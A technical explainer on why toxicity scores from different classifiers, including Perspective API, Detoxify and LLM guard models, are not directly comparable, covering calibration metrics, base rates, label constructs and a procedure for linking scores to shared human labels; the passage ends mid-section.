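# Calibrating toxicity scores across classifiers: why scores from different toxicity models cannot be compared directly

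## What is a toxicity score, and when is it calibrated?

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text, usually an online comment, and estimates how toxic it is. The estimate, called a toxicity score, is a number that usually lies between 0 and 1. News sites and social platforms use toxicity scores to pick out comments for moderators to review. Social scientists use them to measure hostility across millions of posts, and developers of language models use them to clean training data and to check how often a finished model produces abuse. The best-known classifier, Perspective API, is a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit and closes on 31 December 2026.

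Whether a 0.7 from one classifier can be compared with a 0.7 from another depends on how their makers built them. Most of these users treat the score as a measurement, which makes the two look comparable.

### From comments to scores

Researchers at Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation built a classifier to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages, and they documented the process in unusual detail in *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017). The concept that a label or score is supposed to capture is called its construct. Their construct was "personal attack", while other classifiers aim at rudeness, hate speech or breaches of a platform's rules.

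The researchers first drew 37,611 comments at random, but only 0.9% were attacks, which is too few for a program to learn much from. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

At least ten crowd workers then read each comment and answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" The team had tried several wordings and kept the one that produced the most agreement, but the raters still often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.45.

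Wulczyn and colleagues tried two ways of combining ten raters' answers into one training label for each comment. If seven of the ten raters call a comment an attack, majority vote gives it a label of 1, while the other method uses the share of raters, 0.7. The choice changes what the classifier's score means. A classifier trained on majority votes estimates the probability that most raters would call the comment an attack, whereas one trained on shares estimates the fraction of raters who would. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a user can't tell which kind they have from the score alone.

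During training, the program turns each comment into features (short strings of characters worked best) and adjusts the weight on each feature until its outputs come close to the labels. The team tested the trained model on comments they had kept out of training and found that it predicted the verdict of ten raters about as well as the pooled answers of three other raters would.

### Thresholds and errors

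Before a moderator can act on a score such as 0.43, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a comment. According to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for commenting software that uses Perspective, the default was 0.8. If a commenter's draft scored above that, the software warned them and let them rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, the software sent it to a moderator instead of publishing it.

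Wulczyn and colleagues settled on 0.425 for their Wikipedia classifier, because at that point the false alarms and the misses cancel out. Scaled to 10,000 ordinary comments, their error rates give roughly this table:

| | Attack, by the raters | Not an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 34 | 91 |
| Not flagged | 34 | 9,875 | 9,909 |
| Total | 91 | 9,909 | 10,000 |

Four quantities come straight out of it.

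- The base rate is the share of comments that really are attacks by the human labels: 91 in 10,000, or 0.9%.
- The flag rate is the share that the classifier flags at this threshold. It is also 0.9%, by design.
- The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the classifier flags: 57 of 91, or 63%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags: 34 of 9,909, or 0.34%.

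Even with a false-positive rate of a third of one percent, more than a third of the flagged comments are harmless, because harmless comments far outnumber toxic ones.

The match between flag rate and base rate is also fragile. In general,

flag rate = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate.

Put in the 16.9% base rate from the blocked users' comments, keep both error rates as they were, and the classifier flags about 10.9%. Anyone reading the flag rate as the amount of abuse would miss more than a third of it. (In practice the error rates would probably shift too, since blocked users write differently from everyone else.)

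### What it means for a score to be calibrated

A score is calibrated when, among all the comments that receive the score s, a share s really are toxic. In symbols:

P(toxic | score = s) = s

If a classifier is calibrated, 70% of the comments it scores 0.7 should be toxic according to the reference labels, which are human judgements of one set of comments under one written definition. A classifier is therefore calibrated only relative to a particular set of labels and population of comments.

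*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of calibration to weather forecasting. One dry day doesn't show that a forecast of an 80% chance of rain was wrong. To check such forecasts, you have to count how many days were wet over a long run of days with an 80% forecast. The paper reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. The forecaster gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain on fifteen occasions, and it rained on eight of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

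To check whether a toxicity classifier is calibrated, we can sort comments into bins by score and plot the share labeled toxic in each bin against the bin's average score. This plot is called a reliability diagram. If the classifier is calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the scores are too low, and points below it mean they are too high. A curve fitted through the points, called the calibration curve, converts a raw score into the probability that a comment is labeled toxic in the reference data.

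Two statistics boil the picture down. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between score and toxic share, with each bin weighted by how many comments it holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{toxic share}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of comments in bin $m$ and $N$ is the number in total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each comment's score $s_i$ and its label $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for toxic and 0 for not:

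$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. (Brier's original version also added the squared error for the "not toxic" class, so it comes out twice as large.)

### Same ranking, different numbers

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well a score ranks toxic comments above non-toxic ones. Take ten invented comments, five of them toxic, and two classifiers that put them in exactly the same order:

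| Comments | Toxic, by the reference labels | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment outscores a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Both models here rank 18.5 of the 25 such pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.74 and would look equally good in a paper that reported only AUC.

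Model A is perfectly calibrated because three quarters of the comments it scores 0.75 are toxic, as are half of those it scores 0.50 and a quarter of those it scores 0.25. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.200. Model B's scores are too low at every level, which gives it an ECE of 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.226. The Brier score is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss measures how far the scores are from the true shares of toxic comments, and it accounts for the entire 0.026 difference between the models. Refinement loss, which is 0.200 for both models, comes from giving the same score to comments with different labels, and remapping the scores cannot remove it.

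At a threshold of 0.7, model A flags four comments and model B flags none. To flag the same four with model B, you would have to lower its threshold to 0.6 or a little below.

A low ECE alone doesn't show that a model can tell toxic comments from harmless ones. A model C that ignores the text and gives every comment 0.5, the base rate, would have an ECE of 0 because half the comments are toxic, but its scores would not distinguish one comment from another. The Brier score reflects this weakness, since model C gets 0.250, worse than the miscalibrated model B. ECE also depends on the number and width of the bins. For both reasons, Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting it together with a measure like the Brier score.

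A moderator mostly needs a good ranking, but calibration also gives thresholds a meaning. With calibrated scores, the threshold that minimises expected loss is the loss from a false positive divided by the combined loss from a false positive and a false negative. If holding back a harmless comment is four times as bad as letting a toxic one through, the right threshold is 4/(4+1) = 0.8. This is also Coral's default, but the default has this meaning only if the scores are calibrated on the publisher's own comments. Calibration matters more to researchers, who rarely want a ranking. They want to know how much toxicity there is and whether it went up, so they need the scores themselves to be right.

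### Perspective API as the common yardstick

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. Jigsaw launched the tool on 23 February 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that the New York Times and Wikipedia had already been working with it for months, and Nieman Lab also listed the Guardian and the Economist as early testers. A demonstration on the website let visitors sort comments about climate change by score, which did not measure whether a comment was true. "I think those people are stupid and short-sighted" scored high, "Over-hyped nonsense" scored in the middle and "Climate changes naturally" scored low.

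Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and other attributes. Crowd workers labelled comments for the original English model on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later multilingual model trained on 38 million human-labelled records, most of them English, drawn from text that clients had sent to the service.

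Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by Rieder and Skop, describes a Perspective score as how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a comment scored 0.9 need not be nastier than one scored 0.6. Lees and colleagues likewise call the output a toxicity probability. But a score described as a probability isn't necessarily calibrated, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) argues that Perspective's scores are not, because Jigsaw normalised them to an even split of toxic and non-toxic comments, which no real comment section resembles.

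Despite this, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021, according to Jigsaw (2021). Hartmann and colleagues attribute its success among researchers to the fact that it was free, took raw text and returned one number, eventually covered 18 languages, and was associated with Google and Wikimedia. Perspective then became part of standard tests for language models, such as RealToxicityPrompts, which uses a collection of sentence openings to measure how often a model continues them with abuse. Anyone who wanted to compare their results with earlier ones then had to use Perspective too.

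To see how far the dependence went, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic literature and found 241 papers that use or study the tool. They sorted them by type of use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline model that other classifiers try to beat | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Measurement in social science | 50 |
| Filtering of training data for language models | 29 |
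| Critique of Perspective itself | 18 |
| Total | 241 |

The second, third and fourth rows matter most. Those 140 papers, well over half of the total, use Perspective to measure toxicity, so its errors carry over into their findings. The 83 baseline papers are less exposed to those errors because they compare Perspective's output with labels from another source.

The total is probably an undercount. The team could not obtain 57 papers that had passed the first screening, and they found 12 of the 241 only by following citations from datasets. The split by type is less certain than the total because one author assigned the categories by hand. Labels from a language model, used as a check, matched the human decisions 97% of the time on whether to include a paper but only 80% of the time on the type of use. The team changed three labels after rechecking the disagreements, and it would take many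 more errors than that to change the overall result.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI capabilities have advanced and that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 77 datasets, but researchers who want to score new comments after the shutdown will need another classifier.

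Keeping the same threshold after switching models can change how many comments are flagged, even if both models give scores between 0 and 1. With models A and B above, carrying the 0.7 threshold from one to the other took the flag rate from 40% to zero on the same comments. Still, it is tempting to reuse a familiar threshold. In a GitHub discussion about Detoxify, an open-source classifier, someone asked about using 0.70 as the cut-off for social science. The reply, reasonable for a casual question, was that Detoxify's scores are probabilities "similar to the Perspective API ones" and that 0.7 "sounds like a good starting point", though the right value would vary with the use.

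Switching classifiers partway through a study changes the unit of measurement. Suppose a team uses Perspective to track hostility in replies to politicians through December 2026, then continues the series with Detoxify. If the average score jumps in January, the team can't tell from the scores alone whether people became ruder or Detoxify gives higher scores to the same replies.

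## Why do models trained on different labels give the same comment different numbers?

Perspective and Detoxify have more in common than most pairs of toxicity classifiers. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its scores can still differ from Perspective's, because a score also depends on how many toxic comments the training data contained, how the model was trained, and how it converts its raw output into a score. Most other pairs also have a more basic difference, because their human raters answered different questions.

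### One rude comment, four sets of labels

Suppose someone replies to a comment under a news article, "Did you even read this? What an ignorant thing to say." The reply is rude, but it insults the comment rather than the person who wrote it, and it doesn't attack an ethnic, religious or other group.

Four sets of labels would treat it differently. Wulczyn and colleagues had their raters look for personal attacks on Wikipedia. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released 1.8 million forum comments with toxicity ratings, a collection known as Civil Comments. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, had crowd workers separate hate speech from tweets that were merely offensive. The fourth set comes from the New York Times, which,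 according to Rieder and Skop, gave Jigsaw 16 million comments together with the tags its moderators had used to explain rejections. Applying each set of instructions to the invented reply gives roughly this:

| Labels | Options | Likely label for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Attack on the recipient, attack on a third party, quoted attack, another kind of attack, no attack | Raters would probably split |
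| Civil Comments | Very toxic, toxic, hard to say, not toxic | Toxic |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, neither | Offensive or neither |
| New York Times | Tags such as attack on a commenter, inflammatory, unsubstantial, incoherent, spam | Attack on a commenter |

Models that had each learned their training labels well would score the reply differently, and each score would be correct by that model's labels. A model trained on the Wikipedia labels would give it a middling score, one trained on Civil Comments would give it a high score, and a hate speech model would score it near zero.

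Even the term "personal attack" doesn't settle the Wikipedia answer, because papers define it differently. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses language models to label online conversations and instructs them not to count criticism of edits or arguments as a personal attack. Under that instruction, the reply is probably not an attack. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) counts condescension and accusations of ignorance as personal attacks, which would include the reply. Its annotators labelled a borderline rude comment an attack if it didn't engage with the comment it answered.

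Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is intended to degrade or insult its members. They told coders that a word alone, however offensive, doesn't make a tweet hateful. Every tweet contained a term from a list of supposed hate speech, but the majority of coders chose "hate speech" for only 5% of the tweets and "offensive" for 76%.

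Anyone who turns this data into yes-or-no labels has to decide whether the offensive tweets count as positive. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors, groups them with the harmless tweets, which makes 5.8% of the 24,783 released tweets positive. Grouping them with the hateful tweets would raise that to 83.2%. A model trained on the second version would learn to give high scores to ordinary swearing, even though the tweets and the raters' answers would be the same. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, conclude that toxicity as Perspective classifies it can't be equated with hate speech in any substantive or legal sense.

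The New York Times tags follow a publisher's policy, which covers more than abuse. A polite comment can be spam or make no sense, and a model that predicts rejection should score it high. The moderators chose the tags for their daily work, long before anyone planned to train a classifier on them. A former community editor told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments got the tag "inflammatory", and that the newspaper would have used finer tags had it known they would be used to train a classifier.

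Other commercial taxonomies use different categories. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has thirteen fixed categories, according to Hartmann and colleagues. It separates harassment from hate, so the reply might score moderately on one and near zero on the other. Open-weight guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as input along with the text. The user can therefore choose what the model measures, but the same model can flag the reply under one policy and pass it under another.

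Scores also depend on how much text raters and models are given. Perspective's raters judged each comment without the conversation around it, whereas one version of the question in *"You" Is Not Toxic* shows raters the earlier post. "Did you even read this?" may look like teasing to a rater who can see the post it answers. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say is missing from its documentation. An insult in the last line of a long comment would therefore not affect its Perspective score, but it could raise the score from a model that processes the whole comment.

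### Perspective's two definitions of toxicity

Perspective's raters worked from a different definition of toxicity than the one its users read. The published definition describes a comment that is rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The raters' instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, described one that is rude "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", so a comment needed to meet only one of the two conditions.

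Using "or" instead of "and" makes more comments count as toxic. Under the instructions, a rude joke is toxic even if nobody would leave over it, and so is a courteous comment that drives someone away. Neither is toxic under the published definition. The reply about the ignorant remark is toxic under the instructions because it is rude, but under the published definition someone also has to guess whether the other person would leave.

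That guess is difficult because toxic posts seem to keep some people reading. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

The mismatch between the published definition and the raters' instructions can make Perspective look miscalibrated even when it reproduces its training labels perfectly. If researchers check its scores against the judgments of people who apply the stricter published definition, those people will label some comments not toxic that deserved a high score under the raters' instructions. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* because they had only the published definition to give their annotators.

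### The share of toxic comments in the training data

Two teams could ask the same raters the same question and still train models that score a comment differently, simply because more of the comments in one team's labeled sample were toxic.

Call the text of a comment $x$ and the base rate $\pi$. Bayes' rule says that the probability that a comment with this text is toxic is

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid x) = \frac{P(x\mid\text{toxic})\,\pi}{P(x)}$$

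The probability that it is not toxic has the same form, with $P(x\mid\text{not toxic})$ and $1-\pi$ on top. Dividing one by the other removes $P(x)$:

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid x)}{P(\text{not toxic}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{toxic})}{P(x\mid\text{not toxic})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The left side is the odds that the comment is toxic. A calibrated score $s$ expresses the same thing as $s/(1-s)$. The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often this text turns up among toxic comments and among harmless ones. The last fraction is the odds of the base rate. So

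odds(score) = likelihood ratio × odds(base rate).

A comment has a likelihood ratio of 9 if its wording is nine times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. At a base rate of 50%, the prior odds of toxicity are 1, so the comment's odds are 9 and its score is 0.90. At 8%, the share of toxic comments in Civil Comments, the odds are 9 × 0.08/0.92 = 0.78 and the score is 0.44. The table also includes the base rates of the different Wikipedia samples.

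| Sample | Base rate | Score at a likelihood ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 0.90 |
| Wikipedia, blocked users | 16.9% | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia, all labeled comments | 11.7% | 0.54 |
| Civil Comments | 8.0% | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia, random comments | 0.9% | 0.08 |

Every score in the last column is correct for its own sample. Developers often want more toxic examples than a random sample contains, so Wulczyn and colleagues added the blocked users. Counting each toxic example several times during training affects the scores in the same way as adding more toxic examples.

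Jigsaw makes an adjustment of this kind when it normalises Perspective's scores to an even split. Vidgen and colleagues understand that it did so mainly to keep a threshold of 0.8 useful whenever it updated the model. This helps moderators avoid resetting the threshold every few months.

If normalised scores are perfectly calibrated on a dataset that is half toxic, a score of 0.7 means the odds that a comment is toxic are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The base-rate odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 2.33. In a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, the base-rate odds are 0.08/0.92 = 0.087, so the same score means odds of 2.33 × 0.087 = 0.20, or a probability of 0.17. Likewise, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.08, and 0.8 becomes 0.26. A comment has to score above 0.92 to be more likely toxic than not.

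The calculation assumes that only the base rate differs between the forum and the half-toxic dataset. The toxic comments in both must be similar, as must the harmless ones, and "toxic" must mean the same thing in each. Real data rarely meets these conditions in full.

Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective on tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2, which is close to the 0.17 above, though probably partly by luck. The base rate alone would turn 0.7 into 0.2 only if about 10% of the tweets were toxic. The paper doesn't give the true share, but it was probably lower. In a sample of 1,000 tweets spread evenly over Perspective's scores, no annotator found more than 103 toxic tweets, and high scores were probably rarer among election tweets as a whole. With a share below 10%, the formula would predict a probability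 below 0.2. The base rate explains why the score was too high, but other things must have affected the size of the error.

Davidson and colleagues' hate speech classifier had a different problem on the same election tweets. The estimated probability that a tweet was hateful never passed 0.4, however high the classifier's score. A lower base rate doesn't explain this ceiling well, because in the formula a score close enough to 1 still means a probability close to 1. Vidgen and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the training tweets were chosen. The keywords Davidson and colleagues used to find hate speech may have little to do with how people abused British politicians.

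### Overconfident networks and guard models

A neural network can learn from the right labels in the right proportions and still produce scores that are too extreme. Training usually gives each comment a penalty of −log(s) if it is toxic and −log(1 − s) if it isn't, where s is the network's score. For a toxic comment, the penalty is 0.105 at a score of 0.9 and only 0.010 at 0.99. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training comments correctly, the easiest way to lower the total penalty is to push the scores further towards 0 and 1. The network makes more mistakes on new comments, but its scores for them are just as extreme.

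The newest candidates to replace older toxicity classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, breaks a safety policy. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks. Its version of expected calibration error compares the probability a guard model gave its chosen answer, safe or unsafe, with how often that answer was right.

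Six of the guards can judge users' messages (prompts). The table shows their calibration errors on seven sets of prompts and the probability of "unsafe" that each guard gave to a prompt containing only a space.

| Guard | Average error | Lowest to highest error | "Unsafe" for a blank prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 9.0–68.1% | 24.5% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9% | 12.2–34.7% | 1.1% |
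| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 7.6–33.4% | 9.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 8.0–50.5% | 70.6% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 8.2–59.4% | 46.9% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4–33.8% | 0.5% |

Even the best average is above 10%, a level Liu and colleagues say people typically consider poor. On one benchmark, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their answers a probability between 90% and 100%, far more often than their accuracy justified.

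Overconfidence explains only part of this error. The benchmarks use selected prompts, and some, such as HarmBench, where Llama-Guard had its 68.1%, consist entirely of harmful requests. Their definitions of "unsafe" also may not match the policy a guard was trained on. These numbers therefore also reflect the differences in constructs and base rates discussed above. The guards date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how a guard released this year would perform.

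The last column is harder to explain. A blank prompt has no content for the guards to classify differently, yet the probability of "unsafe" ranges from 0.5% to 70.6%. Each guard seems to have its own default score. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with chatbot replies. When they replaced the reply with a space, the three Llama-Guard models gave "safe" an average probability of about 63% after a harmless prompt, and between 16% and 29% after a harmful one. The reply was the same in both cases, so its score depended partly on the prompt.

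WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on prompts designed to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, but its calibration error on the same prompts was 34.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts the model caught with the share of prompts it flagged that were harmful.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the scores after training. One method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, which pulls extreme probabilities towards 0.5 if the constant is larger than 1. They chose the constant on one benchmark and used it on the others. On prompts, the average errors changed little, and the largest improvement was 2.2 points, for Llama-Guard. On chatbot replies, the method reduced the error of eight of the nine guards but raised that of the best-calibrated one, MD-Judge, from 11.4% to 14.5%.

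The second method, contextual calibration, corrects for the default by dividing the probability of each answer by its probability for a blank input. It lowered the average error on prompts for five of the six guards, by at most 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard's error rose because it assigns "unsafe" a probability of only 0.5% for a blank prompt, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 and raises a score of 1% to 67%.

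These repairs behave differently because they correct different errors. On a log-odds scale, a wrong base rate shifts every score by the same amount, while overconfidence stretches scores away from 0.5. Temperature scaling can undo the stretching, but it always leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't correct for a base rate of 8%.

### What kind of number the model returns

Scores between 0 and 1 can also come from different calculations. A conventional classifier computes a raw value $z$ for each attribute and converts it with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. It converts each attribute separately, so a comment can score 0.9 for both toxicity and insult. Other classifiers produce category scores that add up to 1. If such a model gives a tweet 0.9 for "offensive", "hate speech" can score at most 0.1, even when some raters would have chosen that label.

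A model trained on the share of raters who called a comment toxic can give a considerably different score from one trained on the majority vote. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, models trained on Civil Comments are meant to predict the probability that an individual will find a comment toxic. Davidson and colleagues used majority votes. If 70% of readers would call a comment toxic, a model of individual readers should give it 0.70. A model of majority votes among ten randomly chosen raters should give it 0.85, the chance that more than half of them would call it toxic. If only 30% of readers would call a comment toxic, the first model should give it 0.30 and the second 0.05.

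A guard model writes its answer as text, so its score needs another calculation. Just before the answer, the model assigns a probability to every word it could write next. Liu and colleagues take only the words for the two permitted answers and rescale them to add up to 1:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}+e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 6%, "safe" 2%, and all other words together 92%. The score is 6/(6+2) = 0.75, even though the model was unlikely to write either answer. The choice of answer words can also affect the score. Some guards answer "safe" or "unsafe", others "harmful" or "unharmful", and others "yes" or "no".

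The calculation needs access to the raw outputs, which many commercial models don't provide. Users of those models can ask for a rating from 0 to 100 instead, but the model generates that rating as text, and dividing it by 100 doesn't make it a probability. Unless the prompt is very clear, a rating of 70 could mean either "70% likely to be toxic" or "fairly nasty".

Severity levels are designed to measure how nasty a comment is. On a scale with levels 0, 2, 4 and 6, a comment at level 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one at level 2, or twice as likely to be toxic. A mild insult can get a low level even if it certainly breaks the rules, and a possible death threat can get a high level even if it might be a joke. Perspective partly separates severity from likelihood by providing a separate "severe toxicity" score, but this score is still a probability, since it estimates how likely a comment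 is to count as very toxic.

Services with many categories leave users to combine the scores, and users often take the highest. Suppose a comment scores 0.4 in each of three categories and all three scores are calibrated. If the categories always occur together, the probability that the comment belongs to at least one is 0.4. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78. The highest score is 0.4 in both cases, so it can badly understate this probability.

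At a fixed threshold, though, taking the maximum flags more comments than any single category would. If each of OpenAI's thirteen categories wrongly flagged 1% of harmless comments, independently of the others, together they would flag about 12%. Several of the categories, such as self-harm, are unrelated to rudeness, so a user who wants to measure toxicity has to choose which ones to include before taking the maximum.

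Documentation doesn't always make clear what a score means. Jigsaw's early Conversation AI site described Perspective's score as a measure of how similar a comment was to comments that people had called toxic. According to later documentation, quoted by a user in the GitHub discussion about Detoxify, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. This is hard to reconcile with the even-split normalisation, under which an ideal 0.8 corresponds to a 26% chance of toxicity in a forum with an 8% base rate. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) write in *Toxic Bias* that the score has no meaning in absolute terms, which is why researchers usually use a threshold, generally between 0.5 and 0.7.

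The model behind the "latest" label on OpenAI's endpoint can also change without notice. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their tests on the grounds that the services' scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

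## How are scores from different models mapped to one set of human labels?

To compare two toxicity models, researchers need a reference that doesn't depend on either of them, such as a set of comments that people have labeled. For each model, they use the labels to estimate how likely a comment with a given score is to be labeled toxic, then compare those probabilities instead of the raw scores. *Classifier Calibration: With Application to Threat Scores in Cybersecurity* (Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio, 2021) gives the example of two classifiers that score the same observation 3.5 and 17.4. Researchers need to convert those scores to probabilities before comparing or combining them.

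### Matching scores through a shared probability

Suppose two invented models, A and B (not the pair from the earlier table), have scored the same comments, and a research team has fitted a calibration curve for each model to one set of reference labels. The curves are

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid a)=\sigma(6a-4),\qquad P(\text{toxic}\mid b)=\sigma(10b-4)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the raw scores and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from the previous section.

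For a raw score of 0.5, A's formula gives σ(−1) = 0.27 and B's gives σ(1) = 0.73. A comment scored 0.5 is therefore probably harmless if the score came from A and probably toxic if it came from B.

A score on A matches a score on B when both give the same probability. That requires 6a − 4 = 10b − 4, so b = 0.6a. For example, 0.80 on A matches 0.48 on B, and both mean a probability of 0.69. The general term for converting scores from one scale to another is linking.

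| Probability of a toxic label | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 27% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 69% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 88% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 95% | none | 0.69 |

A's curve stops at 0.88, so B's scores above 0.60 have no equivalent on A. A publisher that wants to automatically remove comments that are at least 95% likely to be toxic can set a threshold for this on B but not on A.

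The match holds only on average. Comments that model A scores 0.80 are as likely to be toxic as comments that model B scores 0.48, but the two groups may contain different comments.

### The procedure

1. Write down the construct and the rubric that raters will apply.
2. Draw one sample of comments from the population under study, and record each comment's chance of selection.
3. Score every comment in the sample with every model.
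4. Have several people label each comment without seeing the scores.
5. Fit one calibration curve per model, using the same labels for all of them.
6. Test the curves on labeled comments that played no part in the fitting.
7. Report how uncertain the curves are, along with anything computed from them.

The construct in step 1 doesn't have to be the one a model was built for. For example, the rubric might ask about rudeness when one of the models detects hate speech. If many comments in the sample are rude but not hateful, the hate speech model's curve will start well above zero. This is correct because a low hate speech score is weak evidence that a comment is polite. The curve shows how likely a comment is to be rude given its score, but doesn't improve the model's ability to detect rudeness.

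For step 3, every model should get identical text, and the team should save the raw outputs with the date and model version. If one model cuts off long comments, as Perspective does, raters should still read the whole comment so that the curve reflects the insults the model missed.

Perspective users have little time left to score a sample before the service shuts down. Only people who already had access can still do so, because Jigsaw stopped handling new access requests in February 2026. After the shutdown, researchers will have to use the archive from Hartmann and colleagues, which holds Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts. A team could label a sample of those texts under its own rubric, score them with a newer model and fit a curve from each model's scores to the labels. The curves would describe the archived datasets, though, which may differ from the comments the team wants to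 study.

In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) describe the labeling in step 4 in detail. They collected 3,460 comments on news stories from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube and had five crowd workers label each one. Workers first practised on five comments with expert answers, then had to answer four test questions correctly. No worker could label more than 100 comments. The majority vote became the reference label.

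A team can also use as the label the share of raters who marked a text toxic, as long as it decides to do so before fitting the curve. It can even fit a separate curve for each rater.

### Which comments to label

A simple random sample wastes most of the labels. At the rate of attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, 1,000 random comments would include about nine. Almost all the comments would have low scores, so there would be very little data for the part of the curve where moderators set their thresholds.

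Researchers therefore often divide the scores into bands and label the same number of comments from each. Vidgen and colleagues took 50 tweets from each of twenty bands, and Wu and Resnick's simulations used up to 200 items from each of ten bands.

For their real comments, Wu and Resnick loosely followed a different plan called Neyman allocation. It gives a band more labels if the band contains many comments or if its comments are hard to predict:

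$$n_h \propto N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of labels for band $h$, $N_h$ is the number of comments in it and $p_h$ is the share that are toxic. Suppose one band has 90,000 comments, 1% of them toxic, and another has 1,000, half of them toxic. A random sample would draw 90 times as many comments from the larger band, while Neyman allocation would draw about 18 times as many. The team has to guess $p_h$ in advance, perhaps from a small pilot.

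Neyman allocation suits a study that mainly needs the overall share of toxic comments. Equal bands are better for learning the whole curve, which linking requires.

Sampling by A's score doesn't distort A's own curve. Within a narrow score band, the labeled comments are a random selection of all comments with roughly that score, so the band's toxic share is still right. But the toxic share of the whole sample is far too high, because the sample has too many high-scoring comments. To recover the base rate, the team has to multiply each band's toxic share by the fraction of the platform's comments in that band and add the results.

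### Why a sample drawn on A's scores needs weights for B

The same sample can give a badly wrong curve for another model. Suppose B scores 2,200 comments on a platform at about 0.4, while A scores most of them low and a few high, and the sampling plan oversamples comments that A scores high.

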